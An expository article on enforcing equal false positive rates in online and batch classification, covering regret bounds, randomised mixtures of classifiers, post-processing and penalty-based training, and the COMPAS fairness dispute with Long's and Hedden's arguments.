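# Equal False Positive Rates in Online Classification and the Regret Cost of Enforcing Them

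## Decisions made one at a time and the mistakes they produce

Online classification is the problem of sorting cases into two classes as they arrive, one after another, while learning from how earlier cases turned out. Lenders face this problem when they approve or refuse loans, as do employers choosing whom to hire and parole boards deciding whom to release. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the field that studies how automated decisions treat different social groups, have proposed rules for such decisions. One of the best known requires equal false positive rates, meaning that among people who should be refused, the same share is wrongly accepted in every group. *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) studies learners that must follow such a rule in every decision, including the first ones, when they know almost nothing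 about the groups.

### A lender and four outcomes

Suppose a small lender sees loan applicants one at a time and approves or refuses each before seeing the next. Each applicant fills in a form with details such as income, debts and years in the present job. The form also shows which of two groups the applicant belongs to, F or M (women and men, in the version of the example that Bechavod and colleagues use). Every loan is the same size, and a borrower either repays it or defaults.

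The entries on the form are the applicant's features. A classifier is any rule that takes the features and returns one of two answers, here approve or refuse. It can be as simple as "approve everyone who earns more than 30,000 a year" or as complex as a neural network. The true label is positive if the applicant would repay the loan and negative if not. The lender makes mistakes because it has to decide without knowing the label.

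An approval also counts as a positive classification, so the decision and the label can each be positive or negative, giving four possible combinations. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 500 from each group, and the lender uses one classifier for all of them.

| Outcome | Group F | Group M |
|---|---|---|
| True positive: would repay, approved | 240 | 340 |
| False negative: would repay, refused | 60 | 60 |
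| False positive: would default, approved | 60 | 20 |
| True negative: would default, refused | 140 | 80 |

The lender has made 200 errors, 120 of them false negatives and 80 false positives. Bechavod and colleagues count every error equally, as does most of the theory. A real lender would probably care more about the defaults, but equal scoring simplifies the arithmetic.

The base rate of a group is the share of its members whose true label is positive, meaning they would repay. It is 60% in group F (300 of 500) and 80% in group M (400 of 500), regardless of the classifier. The false positive rate, which does depend on the classifier, counts only the people who would default. It is the share of them whom the lender approves, 30% in F (60 of 200) and 20% in M (20 of 100). The false negative rate is the share of would-be repayers whom the lender refuses, 20% in F and 15% in M.

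A positive classification benefits the person who receives it in lending, but often harms them in criminal justice. A University of Toronto lecture gives the example of a tool that sorts defendants into high-risk and low-risk buckets, where "positive" means high risk. In both groups of defendants, 80% of the high-risk bucket and 10% of the low-risk bucket go on to reoffend. The tool puts 60% of group A and 50% of group B in the high-risk bucket. Out of 100 people in group A, 12 in the high-risk bucket and 36 in the low-risk bucket would not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 12 in 48, or 25%. For group B, it is 10 in 55, or about 18%. The rate is calculated the same way in lending, but its moral significance is nearly opposite, because a false positive there is a person who gets a loan and fails to repay it, rather than a person wrongly marked as dangerous.

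### Where the applicants come from

The lender's task would not be hard if it knew in advance what sort of people were going to apply. The usual way to model its ignorance is to assume that applicants come from a fixed probability distribution that the lender doesn't know. Each applicant has a set of features, a group and a true label, and is drawn independently of the applicants before them.

Everything the lender wants to know depends on that mix, including each group's base rate and how well income predicts repayment in one group compared with the other. Someone who could see all the tickets could work out the best classifier before the first applicant arrived. The lender can only infer the mix from the tickets drawn so far, and a small sample can mislead. In the table, the lender approved 20 of the 100 would-be defaulters from group M. Under the same classifier, another 100 from the same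 urn could easily have included 15 or 25 approvals.

The fixed urn is an idealisation that fits lending poorly. Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues (2018) point out in *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice* that the labels change with the economy, and that one loan can affect whether the borrower, or people around the borrower, will be able to repay the next. They drop the assumption. Bechavod and colleagues keep it, which is the natural place to start because a learner that has trouble with a fixed urn will hardly do better with a changing one.

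### Learning first and learning on the job

In batch learning, all the data come first. A bank with ten years of loan records, for example, can look for the classifier that makes the fewest errors on those records, then apply that one rule to new applicants. In online learning, the algorithm must predict on each new data point before it uses the feedback to update its model, as Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi explains in his foreword to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019). The new lender has to work this way, deciding on the first applicant with no records and on the hundredth with whatever it has learned from the first ninety-nine.

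The two settings also count errors differently. A statistician can try out a thousand bad classifiers on old records without harming anyone, because only the final rule is used to make real decisions. Every decision the online lender makes affects a real applicant, so an error on applicant 3 counts as much as an error on applicant 900.

Such a learner can't reasonably be expected to make zero errors. Some people with excellent forms lose their jobs the month after the loan comes through, and no rule that reads only the form can identify them. Orabona illustrates this with a guessing game. In each round, a player guesses a number drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the player's loss is the squared distance between the guess and the number. A player who knew the distribution would always guess its mean, and would still have an average loss per round equal to the variance. So the sensible measure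 is how much more a player who doesn't know the distribution loses than one who does.

That difference is the regret. For a learner that makes T decisions,

Regret(T) = (expected errors of the learner over T rounds) − (expected errors of the best fixed policy over the same T rounds).

A round is one applicant, T is the horizon, and a policy is the rule the lender uses in a round, which may choose between classifiers at random. "Expected" means averaged over the random draws. In the example of 1,000 applicants, suppose the classifier in the table, with its 200 errors, is the best fixed rule. An online lender who starts with no data and improves along the way makes 230 errors, so its regret is 30. The lender would have made the other 200 errors even with full knowledge of the urn, because applicants are hard to predict.

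The "best" rule is always the best within some stated set of rules, so regret depends on which set is chosen. If the set contained only "approve everyone" and "refuse everyone", the same lender would look very good, because those two rules make 300 and 700 errors on these applicants. Regret measured against a weak set can be small or negative even when the learner performs poorly.

Orabona traces the idea of regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, who introduced it in 1951 but disliked the name, which he found "charged with emotion". The mathematician John Milnor seems to have supplied the term the same year.

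### How fast regret grows

Whether a regret of 30 after 1,000 applicants is good or bad depends on how regret grows as more applicants come in. If the lender keeps making 3 more errors per hundred applicants than the best rule, its regret will be 300 after 10,000 applicants and 30,000 after a million. Theorists call this regret linear because it grows in proportion to T. If regret grows more slowly than T, then regret divided by T shrinks towards zero, and the learner catches up in the sense that its error rate approaches that of the best rule. Its early errors still count, and its total regret may keep rising forever, but each new applicant adds less to it, on average, than the ones before.

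Three growth rates come up again and again.

| Applicants (T) | √T | T^(2/3) | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 464 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Regret of √T comes to one extra error per 100 applicants when T is 10,000 and one per 1,000 when T is a million. Regret of T^(2/3) comes to between four and five extra errors per 100 applicants when T is 10,000 and one per 100 when T is a million. For both learners, the number of extra errors per applicant approaches zero as T grows, but at a million applicants the learner with T^(2/3) regret has made ten times as many extra errors as the other.

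The table leaves out constant factors, as theorems about regret usually do, but at short horizons the constants can matter more than the rate. The lender who is stuck at 3 extra errors per hundred applicants has linear regret, yet after 10,000 applicants that regret is 300, compared with 464 for a learner whose regret is exactly T^(2/3). The second learner has lower regret only after about 37,000 applicants, which is more than a small lender may ever see.

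The square root comes from how quickly a classifier improves with more data. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give the standard result for batch learning. The classifier with the fewest errors on n labelled examples will have an error rate on new cases roughly 1/√n higher than that of the best classifier in the set. (The number of classifiers in the set also matters, but only through the square root of its logarithm.) A lender that learns the true label of every applicant, including those it refuses, and refits its classifier after each one would have an excess error of about 1/√1 on the first applicant, 1/√2 on the second, and so on. Over T applicants these terms sum to about 2√T, so regret is roughly √T even when the lender sees every label.

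### Trying things out

Most decision-makers see only the results of what they chose to do. A lender who refuses an applicant will not find out whether that applicant would have repaid. Each decision should therefore be right for the person it affects and also produce evidence for later decisions. Exploitation means taking the decision that looks best on present evidence, and exploration means taking one that may look worse in order to learn from it. A learner that only exploits can settle permanently on the worse option. Foster and Rakhlin give an example with two options. One always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing, so the second is better on average. A learner tries each once and from then on takes whichever has the higher average so far. One time in four, the better option gives nothing on its only trial, the learner never returns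 to it, and regret grows in proportion to T. A learner that only explores does no better, because it never uses what it has learned.

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) calculates how much to explore under the simplest plan, which is to try two options N times each and then commit to the one that did better. (A "bandit" is a slot machine, and in the classic problem a gambler chooses among several.) The trials add at most N to the regret, since half of them go to the better option. After the trials, the learner can still mistake the worse option for the better one, but only if the two are within about 1/√N of each other, so committing adds at most about T/√N over T rounds. Over a million rounds, with 1,000 trials of each option, these two bounds add up to about 33,000, nearly all from committing to the wrong option. With 100,000 trials of each, they add up to about 103,000,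 nearly all from the trials. The two bounds are equal at N = T^(2/3), which is where the exponent 2/3 comes from. Here that is 10,000 trials of each option, for a total of about 20,000.

The plan is wasteful because it fixes the amount of exploration before seeing any evidence. Slivkins's better method alternates between the options and drops one as soon as the evidence against it is clear. This takes longer when the options are close, but then each wrong choice loses very little. If neither option has been dropped after t rounds, the gap between them is at most about 1/√t, so the loss so far is at most about t × 1/√t = √t. Up to logarithmic factors, this brings regret back down to √T, and Foster and Rakhlin show that no method can guarantee a better rate.

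The discussion so far assumes that the learner may try any classifier, but a lender required to have equal false positive rates in groups F and M may not. Any classifier the lender tries will make false positives in both groups, and the lender cannot tell whether the rates are equal until it has seen enough people from each. The classifiers it most needs to test are the ones it knows least about, so they are also the ones whose fairness it is least sure of. The question is how much the fairness requirement adds to regret when the learner does not yet know how the groups behave.

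## What equal false positive rates require of a classifier

Answering that question takes an exact statement of the fairness requirement. Bechavod and colleagues write it for a policy. The false positive rate of a policy π in group j is

FPR_j(π) = P(π approves | group j, true label negative),

the chance that π approves a person drawn at random from the members of group j who would default. If π mixes classifiers at random, this chance covers both the draw of the person and the draw of the classifier. The rate gap is the difference between the groups,

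Δ(π) = FPR_M(π) − FPR_F(π),

and the constraint with tolerance γ is |Δ(π)| ≤ γ. If γ is 0, the two rates must be identical. If γ is 0.05, they may differ by up to five percentage points in either direction. The rates are those of the whole population the applicants come from, so a policy with equal rates among last year's applicants may still break the constraint.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply from each group and the lender uses one classifier, Rule A, for all of them. In group M, 400 applicants would default and Rule A approves 120 of them, a false positive rate of 30%. In group F, 200 would default and it approves 30, a rate of 15%. The 15-point gap violates the constraint if the tolerance is 5 points. Group M has four times as many false positives as group F, but the constraint adjusts for M having twice as many would-be defaulters. The lender could close the gap by reducing M's false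 positives to 60, by raising F's to 60, or by approving 80 would-be defaulters from M and 40 from F, which makes both rates 20%. This definition treats all three options as equally fair.

### The same applicants under other criteria

The constraint does not restrict decisions about applicants who would repay. Several other well-known criteria do, so distinguishing between the criteria requires the rest of Rule A's decisions. Rule A refuses 90 of the 600 applicants in group M who would repay, and 160 of the 800 in group F. Including false positives, it makes 400 errors on 2,000 applicants, an error rate of 20%.

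| Criterion | What must match across groups | Group M | Group F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | Share approved, among those who would default | 30% | 15% |
| Equal false negative rates | Share refused, among those who would repay | 15% | 20% |
| Equalised odds | Both of the above | 30% and 15% | 15% and 20% |
| Demographic parity | Share approved, among all applicants | 63% | 67% |
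| Calibration | Share who would repay, among the approved and among the refused | 81% and 24% | 96% and 48% |

Rule A meets none of these criteria exactly. With a tolerance of 5 points, it satisfies equal false negative rates and demographic parity but fails the others.

A change that helps a classifier meet one criterion can move it further from another. If a classifier approves 60 of F's defaulters instead of 30 and otherwise decides as Rule A does, the false positive rates are equal at 30%. But F's approval rate rises to 70%, so the gap in approval rates grows from 4 points to 7. The false negative rates don't change, so equalised odds still fails.

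Demographic parity is the only criterion in the table that ignores the true label. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to it. First, a lender could satisfy it by approving the 600 people in M who would repay and 600 people chosen at random from F. Second, a lender with perfect foresight, who approved exactly the people who would repay, would violate it, because the approval rates would be 60% and 80%. Perfect foresight satisfies all the other criteria in the table. Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds partly for this reason.

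Calibration is strictly a property of scores, and means that a given score corresponds to the same repayment frequency in every group. The table treats "approved" and "refused" as a score with two values. When base rates differ and the classifier is imperfect, calibration and equalised odds generally cannot both hold. The dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, stems from this conflict.

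### The trap of sign

So far a positive decision has been an approval. Suppose the lender keeps all of Rule A's decisions but relabels them so that "positive" means "bad risk". A false positive is then a refusal of someone who would have repaid, and Rule A's false positive rates become 15% in M and 20% in F. The gap has shrunk from 15 points to 5 and changed sign. Equal false positive rates under one convention are equal false negative rates under the other, so whether a lender with a tolerance of 5 points meets the requirement depends on which outcome it calls positive.

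Both conventions are common, even for the same kind of decision. In the University of Toronto lecture's example about defendants, "positive" means high risk. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) uses data on reoffending in which "no recidivism" is the positive outcome.

The names of the criteria are also confusing. Hardt and colleagues introduced "equal opportunity" for a benefit such as a loan. It requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group, which means equal true positive rates and therefore equal false negative rates. Bechavod and colleagues also use the name for equal false positive rates. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) defines equal opportunity as equality of false positive rates alone, but then explains it as an equal chance for members of the positive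 class to be correctly classified as positive, which describes equal true positive rates. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) calls equal false positive rates "predictive equality". A reader who meets any of these terms should check what a positive classification means and who receives it.

### Rules that ignore the applicant

A lender who knows nothing about its applicants can still be certain of satisfying the constraint by using a rule that ignores differences between them. Approving everyone gives a false positive rate of 100% in both groups, refusing everyone gives 0%, and approving 40% of applicants by lottery gives 40%. The gap is exactly zero in each case, whatever the population. These rules also satisfy equal false negative rates, equalised odds and demographic parity. However, approving everyone fails calibration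 here, since 60% of the approved people in M would repay, compared with 80% in F.

Approving everyone and refusing everyone both give a zero gap, but on the 2,000 applicants they make 600 and 1,400 errors, compared with 400 for Rule A. A zero gap is therefore no evidence that a classifier is good, and the useful problem is to find the policy with the fewest errors among those whose gap is within the tolerance.

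### Mixing two unfair rules

That policy may be a random mixture of rules. Suppose the lender also has Rule B, which approves 80 of M's 400 defaulters (20%) and 50 of F's 200 (25%). Its gap is −5 points, and it makes 480 errors, a rate of 24%. With zero tolerance, neither rule is allowed. But for each applicant, the lender can use Rule A with probability ¼ and Rule B with probability ¾. The false positive rate is then ¼ × 30 + ¾ × 20 = 22.5% in group M and ¼ × 15 + ¾ × 25 = 22.5% in group F. The gap is zero, and the error rate is ¼ × 20 + ¾ × 24 = 23%, well below the 30% from approving everyone.

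Bechavod and colleagues give an extreme example with two rules. One approves every woman and no man, and the other does the reverse, so each has the largest possible gap in false positive rates. An even mixture of the two approves every applicant with probability 1/2, so it has a gap of zero and no predictive value.

Mixing works because a false positive rate is an average over a fixed set of people, those who would default. The classifier doesn't affect who is in that set, so the rate of a mixture is the weighted average of the rates of its parts. Calibration lacks this property because the share of approved applicants who repay is an average over the approved, and that set changes with the classifier. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) excludes calibration from its general method for this reason, but the method covers both equal error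 rates and demographic parity.

A positive tolerance lets the lender use more of the accurate rule.

| Tolerance | Share of Rule A | Share of Rule B | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | ¼ | ¾ | 23% |
| 5 points | ½ | ½ | 22% |
| 10 points | ¾ | ¼ | 21% |
| 15 points | all | none | 20% |

### Why two classifiers are enough

Bechavod and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of classifiers, some best policy within the tolerance mixes at most two of them, so the lender gains nothing by mixing three or more.

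The proof uses a plot in which each classifier is a point, with its error rate on the horizontal axis and its rate gap on the vertical axis. Rule A is at (20, 15), Rule B at (24, −5), approving everyone at (30, 0) and refusing everyone at (70, 0). A mixture of two classifiers lies on the straight line between their points, at a position that depends on the weights. All possible mixtures fill the polygon that a rubber band would form if stretched around the points. The constraint allows only the horizontal strip of this polygon from −γ to +γ, and the best policy is the leftmost point in the strip.

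That point is on the edge of the polygon, because from any interior point there is room to move further left within the strip. If the polygon's leftmost corner is within the strip, the best policy is the single classifier at that corner, and the constraint does not raise the error rate. Otherwise the best point is where the border of the strip crosses a side of the polygon, and the best policy is a mixture of the two classifiers at the ends of that side. In the example, the side runs from Rule A to Rule B. With zero tolerance, the strip is just the horizontal line at gap zero, which crosses that side at an error rate of 23%.

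The best mixture needs at most two classifiers because there is only one gap to control. The search over infinitely many mixtures therefore reduces to a search over pairs of classifiers and one weight for each pair. Equalised odds adds a second gap, for false negatives, so the picture has three dimensions and the best mixture may need three classifiers.

### Adjusting a score after training

All this assumes that the lender knows the rates. In the batch setting, it can estimate them from records that include every person's group and true label. There are two main ways to enforce the constraint on such data.

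Hardt and colleagues use post-processing, which leaves the trained model unchanged and changes how the lender uses its output. Suppose the model gives each applicant a score, with higher scores meaning that repayment is more likely. The lender sets a separate cut-off for each group. It can raise M's cut-off until only 15% of M's defaulters clear it, lower F's cut-off until 30% of F's defaulters do, or choose any common rate in between. It picks the rate that produces the fewest errors. If the score takes enough distinct values, two fixed cut-offs are enough to equalize the false positive rates.

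Equalised odds is harder to satisfy because moving a group's cut-off changes both its false positive rate and its true positive rate, and the two groups may have no pair of rates in common except when the lender approves everyone or nobody. Hardt and colleagues therefore give each group two cut-offs. The lender approves everyone above the higher one, refuses everyone below the lower one and approves those in between at random with a fixed probability. Randomising can only make a group's predictions worse, so the group that the score predicts least well limits the accuracy for everyone.

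"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" tests its fairness constraints on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. Its hypothetical lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay, so a default costs the lender about four and a half times as much as rejecting someone who would have repaid. The paper reports profit as a share of what an unconstrained lender would make.

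| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal true positive rates | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

They did not test equal false positive rates alone. In the table, equal true positive rates cost 7.2% of the profit, and equalised odds, which also requires equal false positive rates, costs 19.8%.

Post-processing is simple, and Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is close to each applicant's true probability of repaying, the adjusted rule is close to the best fair rule of any kind. It remains a standard tool. For example, *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) uses it to equalise error rates before turning to the conflict with predictive parity, the requirement that approved applicants repay equally often in each group. But to use post-processing, the lender has to know each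 applicant's group when deciding, and has to apply different cut-offs to people with the same score.

*Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) points out separate problems with the coin toss: the lender ignores differences in score between the two cut-offs, an applicant's chance of approval jumps at each cut-off, and people in one group may have odds that nobody in the other group can have. The objection to randomness also applies to mixtures. Under the ¼ to ¾ mixture, an applicant whom Rule A approves and Rule B refuses has a one in four chance of getting the loan.

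### Putting a price on the gap

Agarwal and colleagues build the constraint into training. Their method charges the classifier for its gap. With zero tolerance, and a price of λ points of error for each point of gap, the training program looks for the classifier h that minimises

err(h) + λ × (FPR_M(h) − FPR_F(h)).

This expression is a Lagrangian, and λ is its Lagrange multiplier. (A positive tolerance requires one multiplier for each direction of the gap, but the idea is the same.) The expression looks like an ordinary learning problem once it is split up person by person. Each error among the 2,000 applicants adds 1/2,000 to the error rate. Approving one of M's 400 defaulters also adds 1/400 to M's false positive rate, so it counts as 1 + 5λ ordinary errors. Approving one of F's 200 defaulters reduces the gap by 1/200, so it counts as 1 − 10λ. When λ is 0.2, these weights are 2 and −1,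 so approving a defaulter from M counts double, and approving one from F lowers the value of the expression.

This is an ordinary classification problem with weights. Every defaulter in M gets a weight of 2, and every defaulter in F is labeled "approve" in the training data. People who would repay keep their labels and weights. Any standard training program that accepts weights can solve this problem without information about fairness or groups. Rule A's total is 120 × 2 − 30 + 250 = 460, and Rule B's is 80 × 2 − 50 + 350 = 460. The rules tie at exactly these weights, and 460 out of 2,000 is 23%, the error rate of their best fair mixture.

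The lender does not know in advance the right penalty for the gap in false positive rates. Agarwal and colleagues find it through a game in which one player chooses classifiers and the other sets the penalty. Suppose Rule A makes the fewest errors of all the available classifiers, so the first player picks it when the penalty is zero. Its gap is +15, so the second player raises the penalty. Once the penalty passes 0.2, the first player switches to Rule B, whose gap is −5, and the penalty starts to fall. Each round with Rule A raises the penalty three times as much as a round with Rule B lowers it, so in the long run Rule B is played three times as often. The final policy draws at random from all the classifiers played, which tends towards the mixture of ¼ Rule A and ¾ Rule B.

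The guarantee bounds both the policy's excess error over the best fair mixture and its violation of the constraint. For most kinds of classifier, the excess error shrinks like 1/√n, as in ordinary batch learning. The violation shrinks more slowly because it depends on the number of records in each cell, meaning one group with one true label. For false positive rates, the relevant cells are the would-be defaulters. If group F has 200 of them, 1/√200 is about 7 percentage points, ignoring constants. A lender with 2,000 records may therefore still be unable to tell a gap of zero from a gap of several points.

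Agarwal and colleagues compared their game-based method with post-processing on four data sets of between 7,918 and 60,420 people, under demographic parity and under equalised odds. Post-processing reduced the gaps until they were statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it sometimes made more errors than the game did at an equally small gap. On most of the data sets, both methods removed most of the gap with little loss of accuracy. The game also needs the applicant's group only during training. A lender that objects to random decisions can instead try a grid of penalty weights and keep one classifier. In the example, that lender would have to choose Rule A or Rule B and accept its gap.

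### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly extends these two approaches to harder problems. Jiang and Dobriban use post-processing. They first work out the best pair of error rates for each group, then randomise an existing classifier as little as possible to reach those rates. They imposed demographic parity, equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates and predictive parity at once, each with a tolerance of 5 points. On COMPAS data, the false positive gap fell from 19 points to 5 and accuracy fell from 68% to 61%. On ACSIncome, a set of US census records, the gap fell from 9 points to 3 and accuracy from 79% to 69%. A benchmark that could see the test labels reached only 62% and 69% accuracy, so most of the loss comes from the four criteria themselves. In the same tests, an earlier method that targets only equalised odds lost about one point of accuracy on each data set,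 with false positive gaps of 4 and 6 points, so on these data the larger losses come from also requiring predictive parity and demographic parity.

Boubekraoui and colleagues extend the pricing game to problems with more than two classes and to several criteria at once. On yes-or-no problems, the original was hard to improve on. In nine comparisons, covering three data sets and three measures of fairness, they counted how often each method was on the Pareto front, where no rival is at least as good on both accuracy and fairness and better on one. The 2018 game with equalised odds was there eight times, the new version with combined criteria seven times, and unconstrained logistic regression all nine times because of its accuracy.

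*Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (2025) does for post-processing what Boubekraoui and colleagues do for the game. It also covers other limits, such as a cap on how often a system may decline to decide. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) gives error bounds for both approaches. After post-processing, the remaining error comes from an imperfect underlying model, the limited number of records and misestimated group frequencies.

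Most methods replace "equal" with "within γ", and the effect of γ on the final classifier is hard to predict. In *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, Barthakur and Chamon (2025) instead enforce equality directly, using a multiplier that may be positive or negative. In their test on COMPAS with demographic parity, exact equality gave about the same disparity as a tolerance of 0.0001, while a tolerance of 0.01 produced a noticeably larger one. Because the test used demographic parity, the result carries over to false positive rates only by analogy.

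## Whether unequal false positive rates are unfair

All of these methods lose some accuracy to bring two groups' false positive rates closer together. That loss is justified only if unequal rates are unfair to someone. People argued publicly about whether they are in 2016, over the COMPAS risk score.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending. Judges in Broward County, Florida, use it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of scores and checked them against arrest records in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. It treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. A false positive here is a defendant who scored 5 or more but was not arrested again within two years.

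| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% (805 of 1,795) | 23.5% (349 of 1,488) |
| False negative rate | 28.0% (532 of 1,901) | 47.7% (461 of 966) |
| New arrest, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |
| New arrest, among those not flagged | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica drew attention to the false positive and false negative rates. Among people with no new arrest, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score had roughly the same chance of a new arrest. The last two rows of the table roughly support Northpointe, though the flags slightly understated black defendants' chance of a new arrest.

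The size of the gap depends on which scores count as high risk. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10, black defendants were three times as likely as white ones to be falsely flagged. The base rates are less reliable than the false positive rates. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica assembled the data had inflated the share of reoffenders. Correcting it lowers the overall rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2% but barely changes the false positive rates, which are calculated only among people with no new arrest.

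### Why one cut-off gives two rates

*Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) explains the pattern with a case unrelated to race. The organisers of a caving trip have to leave out anyone over six feet tall. They know the length of each person's stride but not their height, so they exclude everyone whose stride is 160 or more. Men and women with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall, so the score is calibrated, and the cut-off is the same for everyone. But more men than women are tall. In Long's figures, the organisers wrongly exclude 20 of the 100 women who would have fitted, a false positive rate of 20%, and 40 of the 80 men, a rate of 50%.

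Suppose that four in five of the people excluded really are too tall, among men and women alike. Then 80 women are rightly excluded along with the 20 wrongly excluded, and 160 men along with the 40. Exclusions are equally reliable for both groups, but men have a higher false positive rate because more men are excluded, which produces more mistakes, and because fewer men than women would have fitted.

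The same reasoning gives a formula for any group. Write p for the base rate and v for the share of flagged people who turn out to be true positives (the predictive value). Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − FNR).

In the COMPAS data, the false positive rate is 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 45%, for black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or 23%, for white defendants. If two groups have the same positive predictive value v and the same false negative rate, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate.

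Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that a yes-or-no prediction cannot have equal predictive values, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across two groups unless their base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. (A tool that makes no false positives is also an exception.) Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. Unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, scores cannot be calibrated in each group and also have the same average in both groups among people who will have the outcome and among people who won't. Scores can approximately meet all three conditions only when the data come close to equal base rates or perfect prediction.

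Neither theorem rules out equal false positive rates on their own. By the formula, a tool could have both equal false positive rates and equal predictive values if the false negative rates were far enough apart. With the base rates in the table, it would have to flag black reoffenders at about 61% of the rate at which it flagged white reoffenders. A lender or a court that equalises false positive rates usually gives up using a single cut-off on a calibrated score.

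### Long's argument from thresholds

Long thinks that giving up the single cut-off is a mistake. Anyone who decides without knowing the outcome puts people at risk of a wrong decision, and a fair procedure, on this view, gives proper weight to the interests of everyone at risk. The weighing happens in the cut-off. If TP, FP, TN and FN stand for the value of each outcome, the best cut-off is the probability

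p* = (TN − FP) / ((TN − FP) + (TP − FN)).

Suppose a correct decision is worth 0, needlessly excluding someone from the trip is worth −4, and letting someone who is too tall go is worth −1. Then p* is 4/5, and the organisers should exclude people who are at least 80% likely to be too tall. If false positives were worse, the cut-off would be higher.

It is reasonable to doubt that an expected-value formula should decide who goes to jail, because needless detention violates a right as well as doing harm. Long accepts this and relies on the weaker claim that the correct moral theory of risk, whatever it is, will lead to some cut-off that reflects how much each kind of error matters.

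Long thinks calibration matters because people with the same interests at stake should face the same cut-off. Suppose a score of 8 meant an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and 60% for black defendants, and judges detained everyone with an 8. A black defendant with that score would run a 40% risk of needless detention, and a white defendant 20%. The judges would in effect be applying a lower cut-off to black defendants. Equalising false positive rates also means applying different cut-offs, but deliberately. To equalise the rates on the caving trip, the organisers must exclude some women while taking men who are just as likely to be too tall.

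The weak point is the assumption that the interests are the same for both groups. Pre-trial detention may well do more damage to black defendants and their communities, and Long agrees that this could justify a higher cut-off for them. Long and ProPublica might therefore recommend much the same change to COMPAS. They would disagree about its size, which Long thinks should depend on the harm done by detention, and the gap in false positive rates does not measure that harm. Long also grants that a high false positive rate can be harmful in itself, for example when a neighbourhood loses many people who posed no danger. That harm should then be weighed with the others.

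### Filbert's complaint

Long's most direct argument is about who has grounds to complain. A teacher marks essays from two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and Section 2 has the reverse. In both sections, 80% of the teacher's Bs are correct. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1, 2 of them by mistake, and 20 in Section 2, 4 of them by mistake. So 10% of the students who deserve an A in Section 1 get a B, compared with 40% in Section 2.

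Filbert, an A student in Section 2 who got a B, protests that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, where his B would have had the same 20% chance of being wrong. Long argues that if members of a group have no reason to prefer being in the other group, they have no complaint of unfairness between the groups. He concludes that if nobody has such a complaint, the groups are not treated unfairly relative to each other.

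The argument depends on why the teacher is equally reliable in both sections. A teacher who ignored sections might mistake one deserved A in ten for a B and correctly recognise eight deserved Bs in ten. In Section 1 that gives 2 wrong Bs and 8 right ones, as in Long's example. In Section 2 it gives 1 wrong B and 16 right ones. The false positive rate is then 10% in both sections, but 80% of the Bs are right in Section 1 and 94% in Section 2.

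So in Long's version something must make a good paper in Section 2 more likely to look like a B. The good papers there may happen to be closer to the borderline, in which case Filbert has been unlucky, and Long is right that moving to Section 1 with the same paper would not help him. Or the teacher may mark Section 2 more harshly, knowing that most of its papers deserve a B, in which case Filbert has good reason to wish he were in Section 1. Long rules this out by stipulating the same grading procedure for everyone, but we can't tell the two cases apart from the figures alone, because both have equal reliability and unequal false positive rates.

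Long also imagines using COMPAS to hand out a cash benefit to people at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants would again have the higher false positive rate, and equalising the rates would mean making it harder for them to get the money. This is a good objection to equal false positive rates as a universal rule. It is weaker against the view that the rates should be equal only where a false positive is a harm, as it is in detention.

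### Coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further than Long, arguing that a perfectly fair algorithm can have unequal false positive rates even for groups with equal base rates. In Hedden's example, everyone gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. The algorithm predicts heads if the labelled chance is above one half, regardless of the room.

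| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

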